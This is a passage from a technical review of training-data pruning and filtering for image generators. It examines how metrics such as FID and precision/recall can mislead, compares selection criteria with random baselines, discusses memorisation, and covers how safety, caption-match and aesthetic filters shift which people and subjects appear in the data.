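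Recall can even rise when some classes become rarer. Vashist and colleagues increased the share of photographs from 100 classes from 10% to 90%, leaving 10% for the other 900 classes. Recall rose from 0.711 to 0.740. Each sphere extends to a neighbouring generated image, so the spheres around the rarer images probably grew as their neighbours became scarcer. FID, however, worsened from 0.76 to 26.64.

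A generated image that lies far from all the others causes a similar problem, because its sphere is huge and every real image inside it counts as covered. Naeem and colleagues proposed the Coverage metric partly for this reason. Its spheres surround real images, so such outputs can't enlarge them, though an unusual real image can still have an oversized sphere.

When the spheres are large, precision and recall can also fail to detect visible damage. Vashist and colleagues distorted 5,000 LAION images by adding noise to their compressed versions. Precision and recall both stayed at 1.00 at every noise level they tried. High scores were easy to get in this test because the reference set contained the original of each distorted image. A generator's flawed image has no original in the reference set, so it is more likely to fall outside the spheres.

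Recall values are also hard to interpret on their own. In one test by Vashist and colleagues, changing the number of neighbours $k$ from 1 to 3 raised a model's recall from 0.44 to 0.70. Yang and colleagues report a recall of only 0.66 for ImageNet's real validation images. A recall of 0.6 therefore doesn't mean a model misses 40% of the kinds of images in the data.

### Scores that try to do better

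Räisä, van Breugel and van der Schaar (2025), in *Position*, tested six pairs of fidelity and diversity metrics on simple artificial distributions where the right behaviour is known. Every metric failed many of the tests. None of the diversity metrics behaved correctly when the real data formed two separate groups and the generated data formed one wide hump over both. All the metrics failed when the real and generated data differed greatly in one dimension but matched in many others. This second failure could matter for a social group whose images differ from the majority's in only one respect.

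Räisä and colleagues accept that artificial data leave out much of what makes images difficult, but they argue that a metric that fails in simple cases is unlikely to work in complicated ones. They conclude that these metrics can't show whether a model is good in absolute terms, though some are still useful for comparing models.

Vashist and colleagues propose replacing the spheres with distances. Their Chamfer-Coverage score is the average distance from each real image $x_i$ to the nearest generated image $y_j$ in an embedding $f$:

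$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\min_j\lVert f(x_i)-f(y_j)\rVert_2.$$

A lower Chamfer-Coverage score is better. Reversing the roles of the real and generated images gives a matching score for fidelity. Removing half the ImageNet classes worsened Chamfer-Coverage from 10.09 to 11.23, while the fidelity score barely changed, as it should.

However, Chamfer-Coverage changes little under milder shifts. When the 100 favoured classes doubled their share to 20%, it moved only from 10.09 to 10.10. It is also still an average, so a small group has little weight. Its main advantage is that every real image has its own distance, so it is easy to average the distances for one group or look at the worst-covered images.

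*CADMA* (2026) describes a score that accounts for frequency. The Coverage metric lets one generated image cover any number of real ones. CADMA instead pairs real images one-to-one with nearby generated images, makes as many pairs as possible, and reports the share of real images that are paired. Subtracting this share from the Coverage metric gives a separate score for "mode dropping", where a model reaches a region but produces too few images there.

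The next table applies this to 95 real images in a large group and 5 in a small one, with 100 generated images. It assumes that any generated image can pair with any real image of the same group.

| Generated images, large and small group | Coverage metric | CADMA's paired share | Mode-dropping score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95 and 5 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 99 and 1 | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.04 |
| 100 and 0 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0 |
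| 50 and 50 | 1.00 | 0.55 | 0.45 |

The paired share detects that the small group has shrunk from 5 images to 1, which the Coverage metric misses. But the mode-dropping score returns to zero when the group vanishes, so a developer has to read it together with the Coverage metric. The last row shows the same problem as FID. A model designed to draw both groups equally appears to have lost almost half the data.

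CADMA's developers tested metrics on CIFAR-10 by moving images from nine classes into the tenth, so that an accurate measure would fall steadily from 1 to 0.1. The average error was 0.252 for Recall, 0.239 for the Coverage metric, 0.051 for an earlier refinement called Clipped Coverage, and 0.039 for CADMA's paired share. The Coverage metric passed a similar test by Räisä and colleagues, but they mostly checked whether a metric moved in the right direction and reached sensible extremes.

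*A New Perspective on Precision and Recall for Generative Models* (2025) argues for reporting a whole curve instead of single precision and recall values. In its simplest form, recall measures only whether the model can reach a region at all, so it would be 1 even for a model that had cut the small group from 5% to 1%. The middle of the curve measures how much the real and generated distributions overlap, which would be 0.96 for that model. The curve holds more information but is harder to summarise, and most researchers still report single numbers.

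### The Vendi score counts broken images as variety

The Vendi score needs no reference set, but it can't distinguish a rare subject from a failed image. With a crude similarity measure of 1 for two images of the same kind and 0 otherwise, a set of 95 portraits and 5 street photographs has a Vendi score of 1.22. Replacing the street photographs with 5 ruined images, each unlike anything else in the set, raises the score to 1.32.

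Something similar may have happened in Briq and colleagues' experiments on CelebA-HQ. When they kept the faces with the largest training loss, FID deteriorated much more than the Vendi score did. They concluded that the model's outputs were varied but of poor quality. A higher Vendi score is an improvement only if fidelity hasn't fallen, and even then it doesn't measure whether the outputs include the subjects in the original data.

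### Guidance and other sampling settings

Guidance makes images clearer and less varied, and users set its strength after training. Researchers who compare models at a single strength may therefore credit pruning with a change that guidance alone could produce. Suppose a model trained on all the data has a precision of 0.70 and a recall of 0.60, and a pruned model has 0.78 and 0.55 at the same guidance strength. Pruning seems to have traded diversity for quality. But if stronger guidance takes the full-data model to 0.78 and 0.56, users could get the same precision and slightly higher recall without pruning, and the only benefit of pruning would be any saving in training.

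The filtering experiment in *MOSS-Image Technical Report* controlled for guidance strength better than most. Its developers generated images at eight strengths from 1 to 5 and used each model's best six-embedding score. Both final models scored best at a strength of 3, so a difference in guidance can't explain the gap between their scores.

The strength with the lowest score may not give the best images. Lee and Pak cite an earlier experiment in which the sampling setting with the lowest FID produced the images that a preference predictor rated worst. It is safer to report precision and recall over the whole range of strengths and compare the models where their precision is equal.

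The models being compared must also use the same number of denoising steps and generate the same number of images. Vashist and colleagues report that the FID of DiT-XL/2 fell from 3.36 with 50 steps to 1.92 with 250, with the same trained network. In their tests, even real photographs scored 4.13 with 10,000 images and 0.85 with 50,000. These differences are larger than some of the gains that researchers attribute to pruning.

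### What an adequate test would report

Scoring each group separately reduces many of these problems. Researchers then compare a group's generated images with the original images of the same group, so the mix of groups no longer affects the result. They measure each group's share of the outputs separately.

| Model | Ordinary FID | FID within large group | FID within small group | Small group's share of outputs |
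|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drops the small group | 0.147 | 0 | No images | 0% |
| Covers both groups but adds noise | 0.229 | 0.338 | 0.338 | 5% |
| Clean, equal groups | 4.067 | 0 | 0 | 50% |

Now the erased group is obvious, the noisy model is worse for both groups, and the balanced model is no longer penalised for its mix. The curator has to decide whether 50% is the right share, because that can't be determined from any score.

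With real images, FID within a small group is unreliable. Yang and colleagues point out that estimating the covariance of Inception-v3's 2,048-dimensional embeddings takes far more than 2,048 images. Recall or Chamfer-Coverage would be better. Researchers should build recall's spheres only from generated images of the same group, or spheres around other groups' images will cover real images that the group's own generated images miss. They should also generate the same number of images per group from each model, since fewer images mean larger spheres.

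The original reference set has to contain enough images of each group. If 10,000 reference images include 500 from a group, a measured recall of 0.60 has a margin of error of about 4 percentage points. With 50, the margin is about 14 points, enough to hide a substantial loss. For rare groups, a researcher should set aside extra original images before pruning. If the data have no group labels, the researcher can cluster the original images and assign each generated image to the nearest cluster centre.

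At least one of the embeddings used for scoring should come from a network that was not used to select the training images. If a loss appears with DINOv2 but not with Inception-v3, that is a reason to look at the images rather than average the two results.

Human raters are still needed to catch losses of diversity that the embeddings miss. Most preference studies compare one image from each model, which can't reveal that a model generates the same face every time. Raters would have to see perhaps twenty images per prompt from each model, with guidance matched across models, and judge variety separately from quality. They should also check some of the group labels by hand, because a classifier that mistakes blurred portraits for street scenes would hide the fact that a model no longer generates street scenes.

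## When does a selection criterion beat random choice?

Even reliable scores for a model trained on pruned data are weak evidence about the selection criterion without a random baseline for comparison. One group of researchers found that density-based selection beat this baseline by a wide margin in some experiments and lost to it badly in others.

### The same criterion on two datasets

In *Pruning then Reweighting*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024) applied the Gaussian score that DeVries and colleagues designed for GANs to diffusion models. They trained one model on CIFAR-10 (50,000 images at 32×32 pixels) and a small model called MDT on ImageNet at 256×256. They also tried a rule that keeps images near the median of each class. The table gives the FIDs.

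| Training images | CIFAR-10, 10% kept | CIFAR-10, 40% kept | ImageNet, 10% kept | ImageNet, 20% kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 8.12 | 4.45 | 130.81 | 51.18 |
| Gaussian score | 22.03 | 9.34 | 95.68 | 18.49 |
| Gaussian score, classes reweighted | – | – | 85.74 | 13.94 |
| Near the class median | 7.39 | 4.31 | 123.60 | 50.63 |
| Near the class median, classes reweighted | 6.71 | 4.18 | 115.62 | 47.85 |
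| Full dataset, for comparison | 3.66 | 3.66 | 17.11 | 17.11 |

The Gaussian score did far worse than random choice at every retention ratio on CIFAR-10, but far better on ImageNet, where training on a fifth of the images with reweighting gave a better FID than training on the full dataset.

The reweighted fifth's FID win over the full dataset is doubtful, because the selection and FID both used Inception-v3 embeddings. Li and colleagues also report CMMD, a distance between real and generated images that uses CLIP embeddings. On CMMD, where lower is better, the full dataset scored 0.86, the reweighted fifth 0.91 and the random fifth 1.45. The win over random choice is therefore much better supported.

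The median rule beat random choice on both datasets, but only slightly. On CIFAR-10 its advantage shrank from 0.73 points with 10% of the images to 0.14 with 40%. The 0.14-point advantage could be due to chance, because Li and colleagues give no results for repeated runs, and Briq and colleagues' random baseline on CelebA-HQ varied by about 0.4 points across three runs.

### What the reweighting does

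The reweighting makes some classes count more in training. It needs a reference model with parameters $\theta_0$, already trained on the full dataset, and a proxy model with parameters $\theta$, which trains on the subset. Let $\ell_i$ be a model's loss on the kept images of class $i$. The proxy and the class weights $\alpha_i$ then play a game:

$$\min_\theta\max_\alpha\sum_{i=1}^{K}\alpha_i\,\max\big(0,\;\ell_i(\theta)-\ell_i(\theta_0)\big),\qquad \alpha_i>0,\quad \sum_i\alpha_i=1.$$

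The weights shift towards the classes where the proxy performs worst relative to the reference, so the proxy's training puts more emphasis on those classes. The average weights over this run become the class weights for training the final model.

The procedure weights classes by how far the proxy's loss exceeds the reference's, so it doesn't necessarily favor the classes that the model renders worst. Suppose portraits and street scenes in the invented collection are separate classes. The reference has a loss of 0.10 on portraits and 0.20 on street scenes, and the proxy has 0.14 and 0.21. Portraits gain weight because their gap is larger (0.04 against 0.01), even though both models do worse on street scenes. Li and colleagues found this pattern on CIFAR-10, where the classes that gained weight were the ones that were already easy to generate. FID still improved in all ten classes, but the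 method isn't designed for fairness.

The best CIFAR-10 result with 10% of the data was 6.71, against 8.12 for random choice. Nearly half of that improvement came from reweighting, and a random subset might have gained as much from it, but the experiments did not include a reweighted random subset.

Training the reference model also takes a lot of compute. Li and colleagues report that training on a tenth of CIFAR-10 with reweighting was 8.32 times as fast as training on all of it, but that figure can't include training the reference model, which itself takes a full-data run. Someone who already has a model trained on the full data has less reason to prune.

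Using the full dataset for the last eighth of the passes was a simpler addition and helped more. It improved FID with the 10% subset from 6.71 to 4.58, and training was still 4.38 times as fast as with the full dataset throughout. A pass over the full dataset is ten times as long as a pass over the subset, so about 59% of the updates in that run came from the full dataset.

### Why did the result reverse?

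Subset size may be the reason, since a tenth of CIFAR-10 is 5,000 images and a tenth of ImageNet is about 128,000. Having too few images per class can't be, because the ImageNet subset has only about 128 per class, against 500 for CIFAR-10. Cui and colleagues also tested K-medoids, which picks images that minimise the average distance from every image to the nearest pick and so favours crowded regions. With ten ImageNet images per class, K-medoids had an FID of 4.13 against 4.63 for random choice when both used D2C's added features. Its recall was slightly lower, 0.24 against 0.26.

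Resolution and the embedding network are harder to rule out. Inception-v3 was trained on much larger photographs, so its embeddings may represent CIFAR-10's tiny images poorly. Li and colleagues favour this kind of explanation, and they got better results on CIFAR-10 with networks trained on CIFAR-10 itself. However, they changed the scoring rule at the same time as the network. With the median rule and 10% of the data kept, three different networks gave FIDs between 7.39 and 7.78, a small range compared with the 14-point gap between the Gaussian score and random choice. Separating the two effects would still require testing the Gaussian score with one of those three networks.

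The median rule and the Gaussian score may also differ more than their descriptions suggest. Li and colleagues say that the median rule keeps the images closest to the class median, which would make it similar to the Gaussian score. But their cut-off is a band around the median, so the rule could instead keep images at a medium distance from the centre. That would explain why the median rule did hardly better than random choice on ImageNet while the Gaussian score did so well.

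Another possibility is that the Gaussian score changed the proportions between classes. The random baseline and the median rule both selected images class by class. The formula for the Gaussian score has one mean and one covariance, and Li and colleagues don't say whether they fitted these separately to each class, as DeVries and colleagues did. A single fit to all of CIFAR-10 could have kept many images of some classes and few of others. Counting the kept images in each class would show whether the proportions changed.

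Training length is the most likely explanation. Li and colleagues fixed the number of passes over the kept images at 2,000 for CIFAR-10 and 60 for ImageNet. Sixty passes over a tenth of ImageNet amount to about six passes over the full dataset, which is very little training for a diffusion model. The random subset's FID of 131 is therefore weak evidence about its images. In experiments by Huang and colleagues, a larger model reached an FID of 4.19 after 3,840 passes over only 10,000 random ImageNet images. Early in training, a subset of similar, typical images has an advantage because it is easier to learn.

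Briq and colleagues' 2024 experiments fit the same pattern.

| Experiment | Rule | Passes over the kept images | FID against random choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues, ImageNet, 20% kept | Gaussian score | 60 | 32.7 better |
| Briq and colleagues, ImageNet, 10% kept | Nearest the cluster centres | 256 | Better |
| Li and colleagues, CIFAR-10, 10% kept | Gaussian score | 2,000 | 13.9 worse |
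| Briq and colleagues, CelebA-HQ, 10% kept | Nearest the cluster centres | About 2,500 | Worse |

The table can't prove the point, because both short runs used ImageNet and both long runs used a much smaller dataset. Separating the effect of training length from that of the dataset would require training one model on the Gaussian subset of ImageNet and another on the random subset until neither improved further.

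Longer training sometimes favours a selection criterion over random choice. In Cui and colleagues' experiments with 50,000 ImageNet images, D2C did worse than random choice after 100,000 steps but better after 300,000. Dataset quantization, which divides the data into bins and samples from each, was slightly better than random choice at 100,000 steps (13.6 against 14.0) and clearly better at 300,000 (4.3 against 6.0). Both methods are meant to keep some variety in the data. Rules that narrow the data may beat random choice early in training and fall behind later, while rules that spread their picks may need more training to show a benefit.

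### A good score from a small subset may come from copying

Huang and colleagues trained the diffusion model DiT-L/2 on random subsets of ImageNet, without D2C's added features. Counterintuitively, the model trained on the smallest subset had by far the best FID.

| Random images | FID after 100,000 steps | FID after 300,000 steps | Passes by the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 35.86 | 4.19 | 3,840 |
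| 50,000 | 36.78 | 11.55 | 768 |
| 100,000 | 41.02 | 11.49 | 384 |

A model that had memorised its 10,000 images could score this way, because its outputs would be real photographs. As a rough check, the 10,000 real photographs in Vashist and colleagues' tests had an FID of 4.13, close to the model's 4.19. The two groups may have prepared their images differently, so the match could be partly luck. A related model, SiT-L/2, scored 4.35 on the 10,000 random images after 100,000 steps and 4.33 after 300,000. Scores should level off like this once a model mostly reproduces its training set.

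Recall scores are a second clue that a model trained on a small subset may copy its training images. Cui and colleagues trained models on random subsets with D2C's added features. When they generated 50,000 images for the evaluation instead of 10,000, recall fell from 0.68 to 0.26 for the model trained on 10,000 images, but only from 0.65 to 0.53 for the model trained on 50,000. Generating more images always shrinks the spheres used to measure recall, but copying would shrink them much further. A model that drew 50,000 outputs uniformly at random from 10,000 memorised images would produce about three quarters of those images at least four times. If each sphere reaches to the third-nearest generated image, the spheres around these repeated outputs would shrink almost to nothing.

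These are inferences from the scores. Neither Huang and colleagues nor Cui and colleagues report a direct test in their main results, such as measuring the distance from each generated image to its nearest training image.

Direct tests on other datasets make copying plausible. *Bigger Isn't Always Memorizing* (2025) describes diffusion models with about 500 million parameters, trained on 2,048 to 16,384 CIFAR-10 images for 262,144 steps. By the end, about 1% of the outputs were copies for the model trained on the largest set, and 100% were copies for the models trained on smaller sets. The training time before copying began grew roughly in proportion to the number of images. *Why Diffusion Models Don't Memorize* (2025) reports the same relationship for small greyscale images of faces, with training sets of 128 to 32,768 images.

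A diffusion model that minimised its training loss perfectly would reproduce only its training images, as with the exact formula for flow matching. *Provable Separations between Memorization and Generalization in Diffusion Models* (2025) proves that a network needs to grow with the number of images to represent this minimum. Pruning therefore makes memorisation easier for a network of a given size. *Understanding diffusion models requires rethinking (again) generalization* (2026) conjectures that most practical datasets are large enough to postpone memorisation beyond any reasonable training budget. Heavy pruning can leave too few images to postpone it that long.

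How much pruning raises the risk that a model copies its training images depends on what the researchers hold fixed. If copying starts after a number of updates proportional to the size of the dataset, a model trained on a tenth of the images starts copying after a tenth of the updates. Pruning makes copying more likely when the number of updates is fixed, as in Huang and colleagues' experiments. In Li and colleagues' experiments, which fix the number of passes through the data, the number of updates shrinks with the dataset, so the risk should stay about the same.

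Models learn something general before they start to copy. In *Bigger Isn't Always Memorizing*, two models trained on separate sets of 2,048 faces at first produced nearly identical images from the same noise, which they could not have done by copying. Stopping training early can therefore prevent copying, but FID is a poor guide to when to stop, because copying also improves it. *On Training Sample Memorization* (2021), an analysis of a large image-generation competition, found that models with better FIDs produced images closer to the training set, with a correlation above 0.95 between FID and that distance. Some correlation is natural, since any good model produces images that resemble real ones.

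Copying inflates precision even more directly. An exact copy of a reference image sits at the centre of that image's sphere, so it always counts as realistic. If a criterion kept 50 of the 1,000 photographs in the invented collection and the model could only reproduce those 50, its precision against the full collection would be 1. If the copied photographs were missing from the reference set, they would still score as well as other real photographs. *Data-Copying in Generative Models* (2023) therefore treats copying as a separate failure from those that precision and recall measure. It defines a copied training image as one around which the model's outputs are unusually concentrated.

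Random pruning makes it easier to test whether a model copies its training images, because the discarded images are a fair sample of the same distribution. A researcher can draw as many discarded images as there are training images and measure how close the model's outputs lie to each set. Outputs that lie much closer to the training images suggest copying. The comparison is less reliable after deliberate selection, because the kept and discarded images then differ in ways other than whether the model trained on them. *The Null Is the Hard Part* (2026) similarly argues that tests of whether a model trained on particular data need a held-out set from a random split.

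A model trained on a small dataset can score well without relying on copying. *Does Generation Require Memorization?* (2025) describes models trained on 300, 1,000 and 3,000 images from CIFAR-10, FFHQ and a small version of ImageNet. An alternative training method matched or improved on the FID of ordinary diffusion training with far less memorisation. Two models with the same FID can therefore differ greatly in how much they copy.

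### Random subsets in fine-tuning

The choice of images might matter less in fine-tuning, because a pretrained model can already do most of the task. When Li and colleagues fine-tuned Stable Diffusion on ten easy ImageNet classes, FID improved from 25.9 with all the images to 23.4 with a random 60%, 21.2 with a random 40% and 20.3 with a random 20%. Every run made 50 passes over its images, so the run on the smallest subset had only a fifth as many updates as the run on the full set. The improvement may therefore have come from the model moving less far from its pretrained state, though Li and colleagues interpret it as a sign of redundant data.

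*EigDiff* provides a broader test, with three runs per setting. Its selection method finds the directions in which the images' CLIP embeddings vary most. It takes the images that lie furthest along the main directions, then adds random picks from four levels along the lesser ones. The experiments used two text-to-image models, Stable Diffusion 1.5 and PixArt-α. Some used pairs in which people had preferred one image to the other, and others used ordinary captioned images. The selected subsets held 7% to 17% of the images.

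The table shows selected results. The scores come from PickScore, a predictor of human preferences, except for the radiology images, where a medical version of CLIP measured how well each image matched its caption.

| Model and dataset | Before tuning | Random subset | EigDiff subset | All images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SD 1.5, HPDv2 preferences | 20.78 | 20.98 | 20.99 | 21.02 |
| SD 1.5, Pick-a-Pic preferences | 20.54 | 20.67 | 20.71 | 21.11 |
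| PixArt-α, Pick-a-Pic preferences | 21.98 | 21.98 | 21.99 | 21.99 |
| SD 1.5, radiology | 15.49 | 21.18 | 21.24 | 24.53 |
| PixArt-α, radiology | 15.45 | 20.49 | 20.92 | 24.27 |

Training on the random subset worked almost as well as training on the full data for HPDv2. The same was true for PixArt-α on Pick-a-Pic, but tuning had hardly any effect there. On the radiology images, which were new to both models, random subsets gave about 60% of the full set's improvement. The full-data runs again made more updates, about six times as many for radiology, so shorter training may explain part of the shortfall.

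The selected subset beat the random one in all 14 comparisons, which is unlikely to be chance. But the margins are tiny and depend on the settings. For SD 1.5 on Pick-a-Pic preferences, the advantage was 0.036 with four levels and only 0.003 with three. Random choice also beat all four established selection methods in three of the settings, including SD 1.5 on radiology. None of these scores measures diversity, so the experiments can't show whether either kind of subset narrowed what the models produce.

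### Does selection repay its cost?

Comparing subsets of equal size ignores the time spent choosing them. *Are Coreset Selection Methods Worth Their Cost?* (Liu and Han, 2026) counted that time along with training. It tested image classifiers, mainly ResNet-18, and no generators. Each method used its best combination of subset size and training length under 16 time budgets across two datasets. A simple strategy did best under every budget: a random subset, a fresh random subset for each pass, or the full dataset, often with fewer passes.

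Most selection methods must examine every image before discarding any, so choosing a smaller subset barely reduces selection time. When Liu and Han kept 5% of ImageNet, selection took 62% to 77% of the total time. They compared selection methods with random choice at equal subset size in 54 cases. Selection lowered accuracy in 34 of them and improved it by more than one percentage point in only nine.

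A selection criterion can beat random choice and still take more time than it saves. On a reduced version of ImageNet with 10% of the images kept, herding improved accuracy by 3.9 points over random choice. A random subset would have needed about 14% of the images to match that, but the time herding spent on selection would have been enough to train on 30%.

Liu and Han also found a sign error in a widely used code library that made herding pick the farthest image instead of the nearest. Correcting the error raised accuracy in one test from 66.4% to 72.2%. Published comparisons that used this code may have made herding look worse than it is.

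Other results for classifiers are more favorable to selection. *Stop Preaching and Start Practising Data Frugality for Responsible Development of AI* (2026) compares several selection methods on ImageNet, including some newer ones, and all of them give higher accuracy than random subsets of the same size. This comparison does not account for the time spent on selection.

Generators usually take much longer to train than a ResNet-18, so the same amount of compute used for selection is a smaller share of the total. Briq and colleagues point out that clustering needs only one pass through an embedding network before training, while training makes many passes that each take more compute. Their loss and gradient scores take more compute than clustering because each needs a small model trained for about 7% of the full schedule.

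Huang and colleagues give the clearest figures for a generator. The table shows what it took to train on 10,000 ImageNet images for 40,000 steps. Every row includes D2C's added features.

| Selection | Hours before training | Training hours | FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 7.4 | 5.6 |
| D2C, with an existing model for scoring | 2.1 | 7.4 | 4.3 |
| D2C, training the scoring model first | 28.1 | 7.4 | 4.9 |

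With a suitable model already available, selection improved FID by 1.3 points for about 28% more time (28 hours), which looks worthwhile. Without one, it improved FID by 0.7 points and took almost five times as long overall. Huang and colleagues compare these total times with the 750 hours that REPA needed on the full dataset. They don't report how a larger random subset would have done with the extra 28 hours.

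## Who and what filters remove, and whether reweighting restores it

A selection criterion can beat random choice and justify the compute it uses, yet still remove some people and subjects much more often than others. Filters for safety, caption match and visual appeal can change who appears in the training images even though they contain no rule about gender, sexuality or nationality. The best-documented case is DALL-E 2, whose filters OpenAI described in June 2022.

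### How a safety filter removed women

OpenAI wanted to keep violent and sexual images out of the training set, so it trained classifiers to find them, starting from a few hundred examples of each kind. It set the thresholds to catch nearly all the unwanted images, even if that meant removing many harmless ones. It reasoned that teaching a model something new later is easier than making it forget what it has already learned. The filters removed about 5% of the dataset, mostly images that did not break OpenAI's content rules.

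To check the filters, OpenAI trained two versions of GLIDE, an earlier text-to-image model, with identical settings, one on the full dataset and the other on the filtered one. Given the prompt "a ceo", the model trained on the full dataset generated more men than women, while the one trained on the filtered dataset generated men almost exclusively.

OpenAI compared the captions before and after filtering and found that the word "woman" had become 14% less frequent and "man" 6% less frequent. It suggested that the dataset may show women in sexualised contexts more often than men, so even an accurate filter would remove more images of women. It also suggested that the classifiers may have been biased.

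These percentages seem too small to explain the CEO pictures. If the two words had been equally common before filtering, "woman" would have fallen only from 50% to 47.8% of their combined total. The filters may have removed a much larger share of the images of women in some settings, or guidance may have exaggerated a modest majority of men. Counts of captions that mention CEOs would help to separate these explanations, but OpenAI published none.

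### Repairing the mix with a weak classifier

OpenAI corrected the mix by reweighting the images left after filtering. In its example, a filter removes 50% of the cats and 75% of the dogs from a dataset that is half cats and half dogs, so two thirds of the remaining images show cats. Doubling the training loss on every dog image restores the balance, much as showing each one twice would.

In a real dataset, nobody can list every category that needs a weight. OpenAI therefore trained another classifier on equal numbers of images from the full and the filtered datasets. For each image, it estimated the probability that the image came from the full one. The weight is

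$$v(x)=\frac{P(\text{unfiltered}\mid x)}{P(\text{filtered}\mid x)}.$$

An image with a 0.8 probability of coming from the full dataset gets a weight of 0.8/0.2 = 4, because such images are four times as common there as in the filtered dataset. In the cat and dog example, a classifier that recognised only the species would give dogs a probability of 0.6, since they make up half of the full dataset and a third of the filtered one. Cats would get about 0.43. The weights are then 1.5 for dogs and 0.75 for cats, so a dog again counts twice as much as a cat.

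Reweighting with a perfect classifier would not change the mix of images. Every image that survives a filter has density $p'(x)=p(x)/Z$ in the filtered dataset, where $Z$ is the retention ratio, so every image gets the same weight, $p(x)/p'(x)=Z$. Reweighting works only if the classifier can't tell exactly which images the filter removed. A kept photograph of a woman then gains weight because it resembles the removed ones. OpenAI deliberately used a weak classifier, a linear probe (a weighted sum) on the embeddings of a small CLIP model.

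After further training with these weights, the filtered model behaved much more like the unfiltered one on the examples OpenAI had found. OpenAI also repeated the word count, weighting each caption by its image's weight. The changes for "man" and "woman" shrank to 1% and –1%, but it is unclear which figure belongs to which word because OpenAI lists the two in an inconsistent order.

The word count is good evidence that the weights corrected the training mix, but it doesn't measure who appears in the generated images. OpenAI also aimed only to undo the effect of its filters, so complete success would have restored the original dataset's mix of CEOs, who were mostly men.

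For its next model, OpenAI loosened the broad filters for sexual and violent images and relied more on narrow ones, such as those for graphic sexualisation and hateful imagery (*DALL·E 3 System Card*, 2023). This enlarged the training set and reduced the bias against generating women. Loosening a filter has an advantage over reweighting because it brings back missing images, while reweighting only changes how much the remaining images count in training.

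### Who fails a caption-match filter

In *Who's in and who's out?*, Hong, Kohno and colleagues (2024) audited a filter that keeps the 30% of web images that CLIP rates as matching their captions best. They applied it to 12.8 million image-caption pairs from DataComp, a public collection for research on data filtering. Pairs whose captions had words such as "lesbian", "gay" or "transgender" passed less often than those with other identity words.

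They also ran face-analysis software on a sample and studied about 11,000 images with exactly one face. The software labeled 42.1% more faces male than female before filtering and 63.9% more afterwards, so the female share fell from about 41% to 38%. Older women passed the filter less often than older men, and younger men less often than younger women. Hong and colleagues call this pattern exclusion amplification, because the filter removes more of the groups that were already scarce.

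The pattern doesn't hold for every group. When the faces were grouped by race using CLIP embeddings, images in the Asian group passed least often and those in the Black group most often. White faces made up two thirds of the images but passed less often than Black or Latino faces.

Language had a larger effect. About 35.5% of the captions were in English, and 48% of these passed. Since the filter keeps 30% overall, English captions would make up about 57% of the filtered set. CLIP was trained mainly on English captions, so it is less reliable at identifying good matches in many other languages. Some of the differences may also come from the websites, since some have better image descriptions than others. Hong and colleagues do not claim that a person's identity causes an image to fail.

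In *No Filter*, Pouget, Beyer and colleagues (2024) tested the effect of keeping only images with English captions. They trained SigLIP, a recognition model similar to CLIP, on three versions of a web collection, using equal compute for each. The table compares the English-only version with one that kept the worldwide images and translated their captions into English.

| Test | English captions only | All images, captions translated |
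|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 70.4% | 68.2% |
| Household objects from 63 countries | 48.5% | 50.0% |
| Landmarks from 84 countries | 43.8% | 49.5% |

ImageNet results alone would have favoured keeping the English-only filter. On the household photographs, which were labelled with family income, the English-only model recognised 62.4% of the objects in the richest homes and 29.9% in the poorest, a gap of 32.5 percentage points. Training on worldwide images narrowed the gap to 27.4 points.

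The order of training mattered too. Models trained on worldwide data and then briefly on English data could match the English-only model on ImageNet and still did better on the international tests. Models that started with English data still did worse on those tests after further training on worldwide data. These results support light filtering in pretraining, at least for recognition models. They also suggest that translating a caption is better than discarding its image.

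### Who fails an aesthetic filter

In *The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment*, Taylor, Agnew and colleagues (2026) audited LAION's aesthetic predictor, which helped select the training images for early versions of Stable Diffusion. They compared about 1.2 billion images that scored at least 4.5 with roughly 625,000 that scored at least 6.5. Captions mentioning women were overrepresented in the high-scoring set, while captions mentioning men or LGBTQ+ people were underrepresented. The high-scoring set contained 15,706 captions with "woman" or "women", 102 with "gay" or "gays", and none with "non-binary".

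This filter therefore raises women's share of the images, whereas DALL-E 2's safety filters lowered it. A pipeline that uses both kinds of filter could leave that share almost unchanged while altering which images of women remain. Auditing a single stage would not reveal the combined effect, and neither would counting the women left after filtering.

Taylor and colleagues also scored 249,351 pictures from the Metropolitan Museum of Art, and only 177 reached 6.5. For several departments, the table compares the number that passed with the number that would have passed if the same share of pictures from every department had passed.

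| Department | Pictures | Expected to pass | Passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| European paintings | 2,289 | 2 | 35 |
| Asian art | 30,597 | 22 | 60 |
| European sculpture and decorative arts | 37,709 | 27 | 1 |
| Greek and Roman art | 30,011 | 21 | 0 |
| Egyptian art | 13,269 | 9 | 0 |
| Islamic art | 13,054 | 9 | 0 |
| Africa, the ancient Americas and Oceania | 6,191 | 4 | 0 |

Taylor and colleagues see a preference for Western and Japanese art in the predictor's scores. The predictor also scores flat, realistic pictures much higher than photographs of objects, which would explain why European sculpture did as badly as Islamic art. Under either explanation, the filter removes traditions known mostly for their ceramics or carvings. Scores also vary by style within Western painting. Of 214 street scenes by Édouard Cortès, 208 scored at least 6.5, but only one of 762 works by Picasso did.

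The predictor's training data help to explain which images it scores highly. About 60% of the images came from an English-language photography contest. Most of the others were AI-generated pictures rated by 294 enthusiasts, and the 50 most active volunteers supplied 87.4% of those ratings. LAION's founder chose how to combine the sources partly by his own taste.

An aesthetic predictor could also favour certain skin tones directly. Xu (2026), in *Fidelity Preference, Not Demographic Preference*, tested this by lightening and darkening the skin in 210 real face photographs without changing anything else. LAION's predictor and PickScore gave their highest scores when the skin was at or near its original tone, and lower scores when it was made lighter or darker. Altering the rest of the picture by the same amount lowered the scores about as much. These two predictors therefore seem to penalise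 editing more than any skin tone. The study's other two predictors did not show the same clear pattern.

The same test was misleading on AI-generated faces. LAION's predictor appeared to score darker skin much higher on those, but on real photographs the difference was much smaller and favoured lighter skin. Lightness is only one part of how people perceive race. Xu cites a larger audit by Abdel Magid and colleagues, in which optimising images for two preference predictors changed over 80% of the Black subjects into people classed as White. That experiment optimised images directly, so it shows that the predictors are biased but doesn't measure what they would do as filters.

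### FairDeDup: choosing which duplicate to keep

Deduplication can also change the mix of people, because someone has to decide which of several similar images stays. SemDeDup, a widely used method, looks for near-duplicates within clusters, as OpenAI did, and keeps the one farthest from the cluster's centre. In 2024, Slyman, Lee and colleagues, in *FairDeDup*, changed only the last step:

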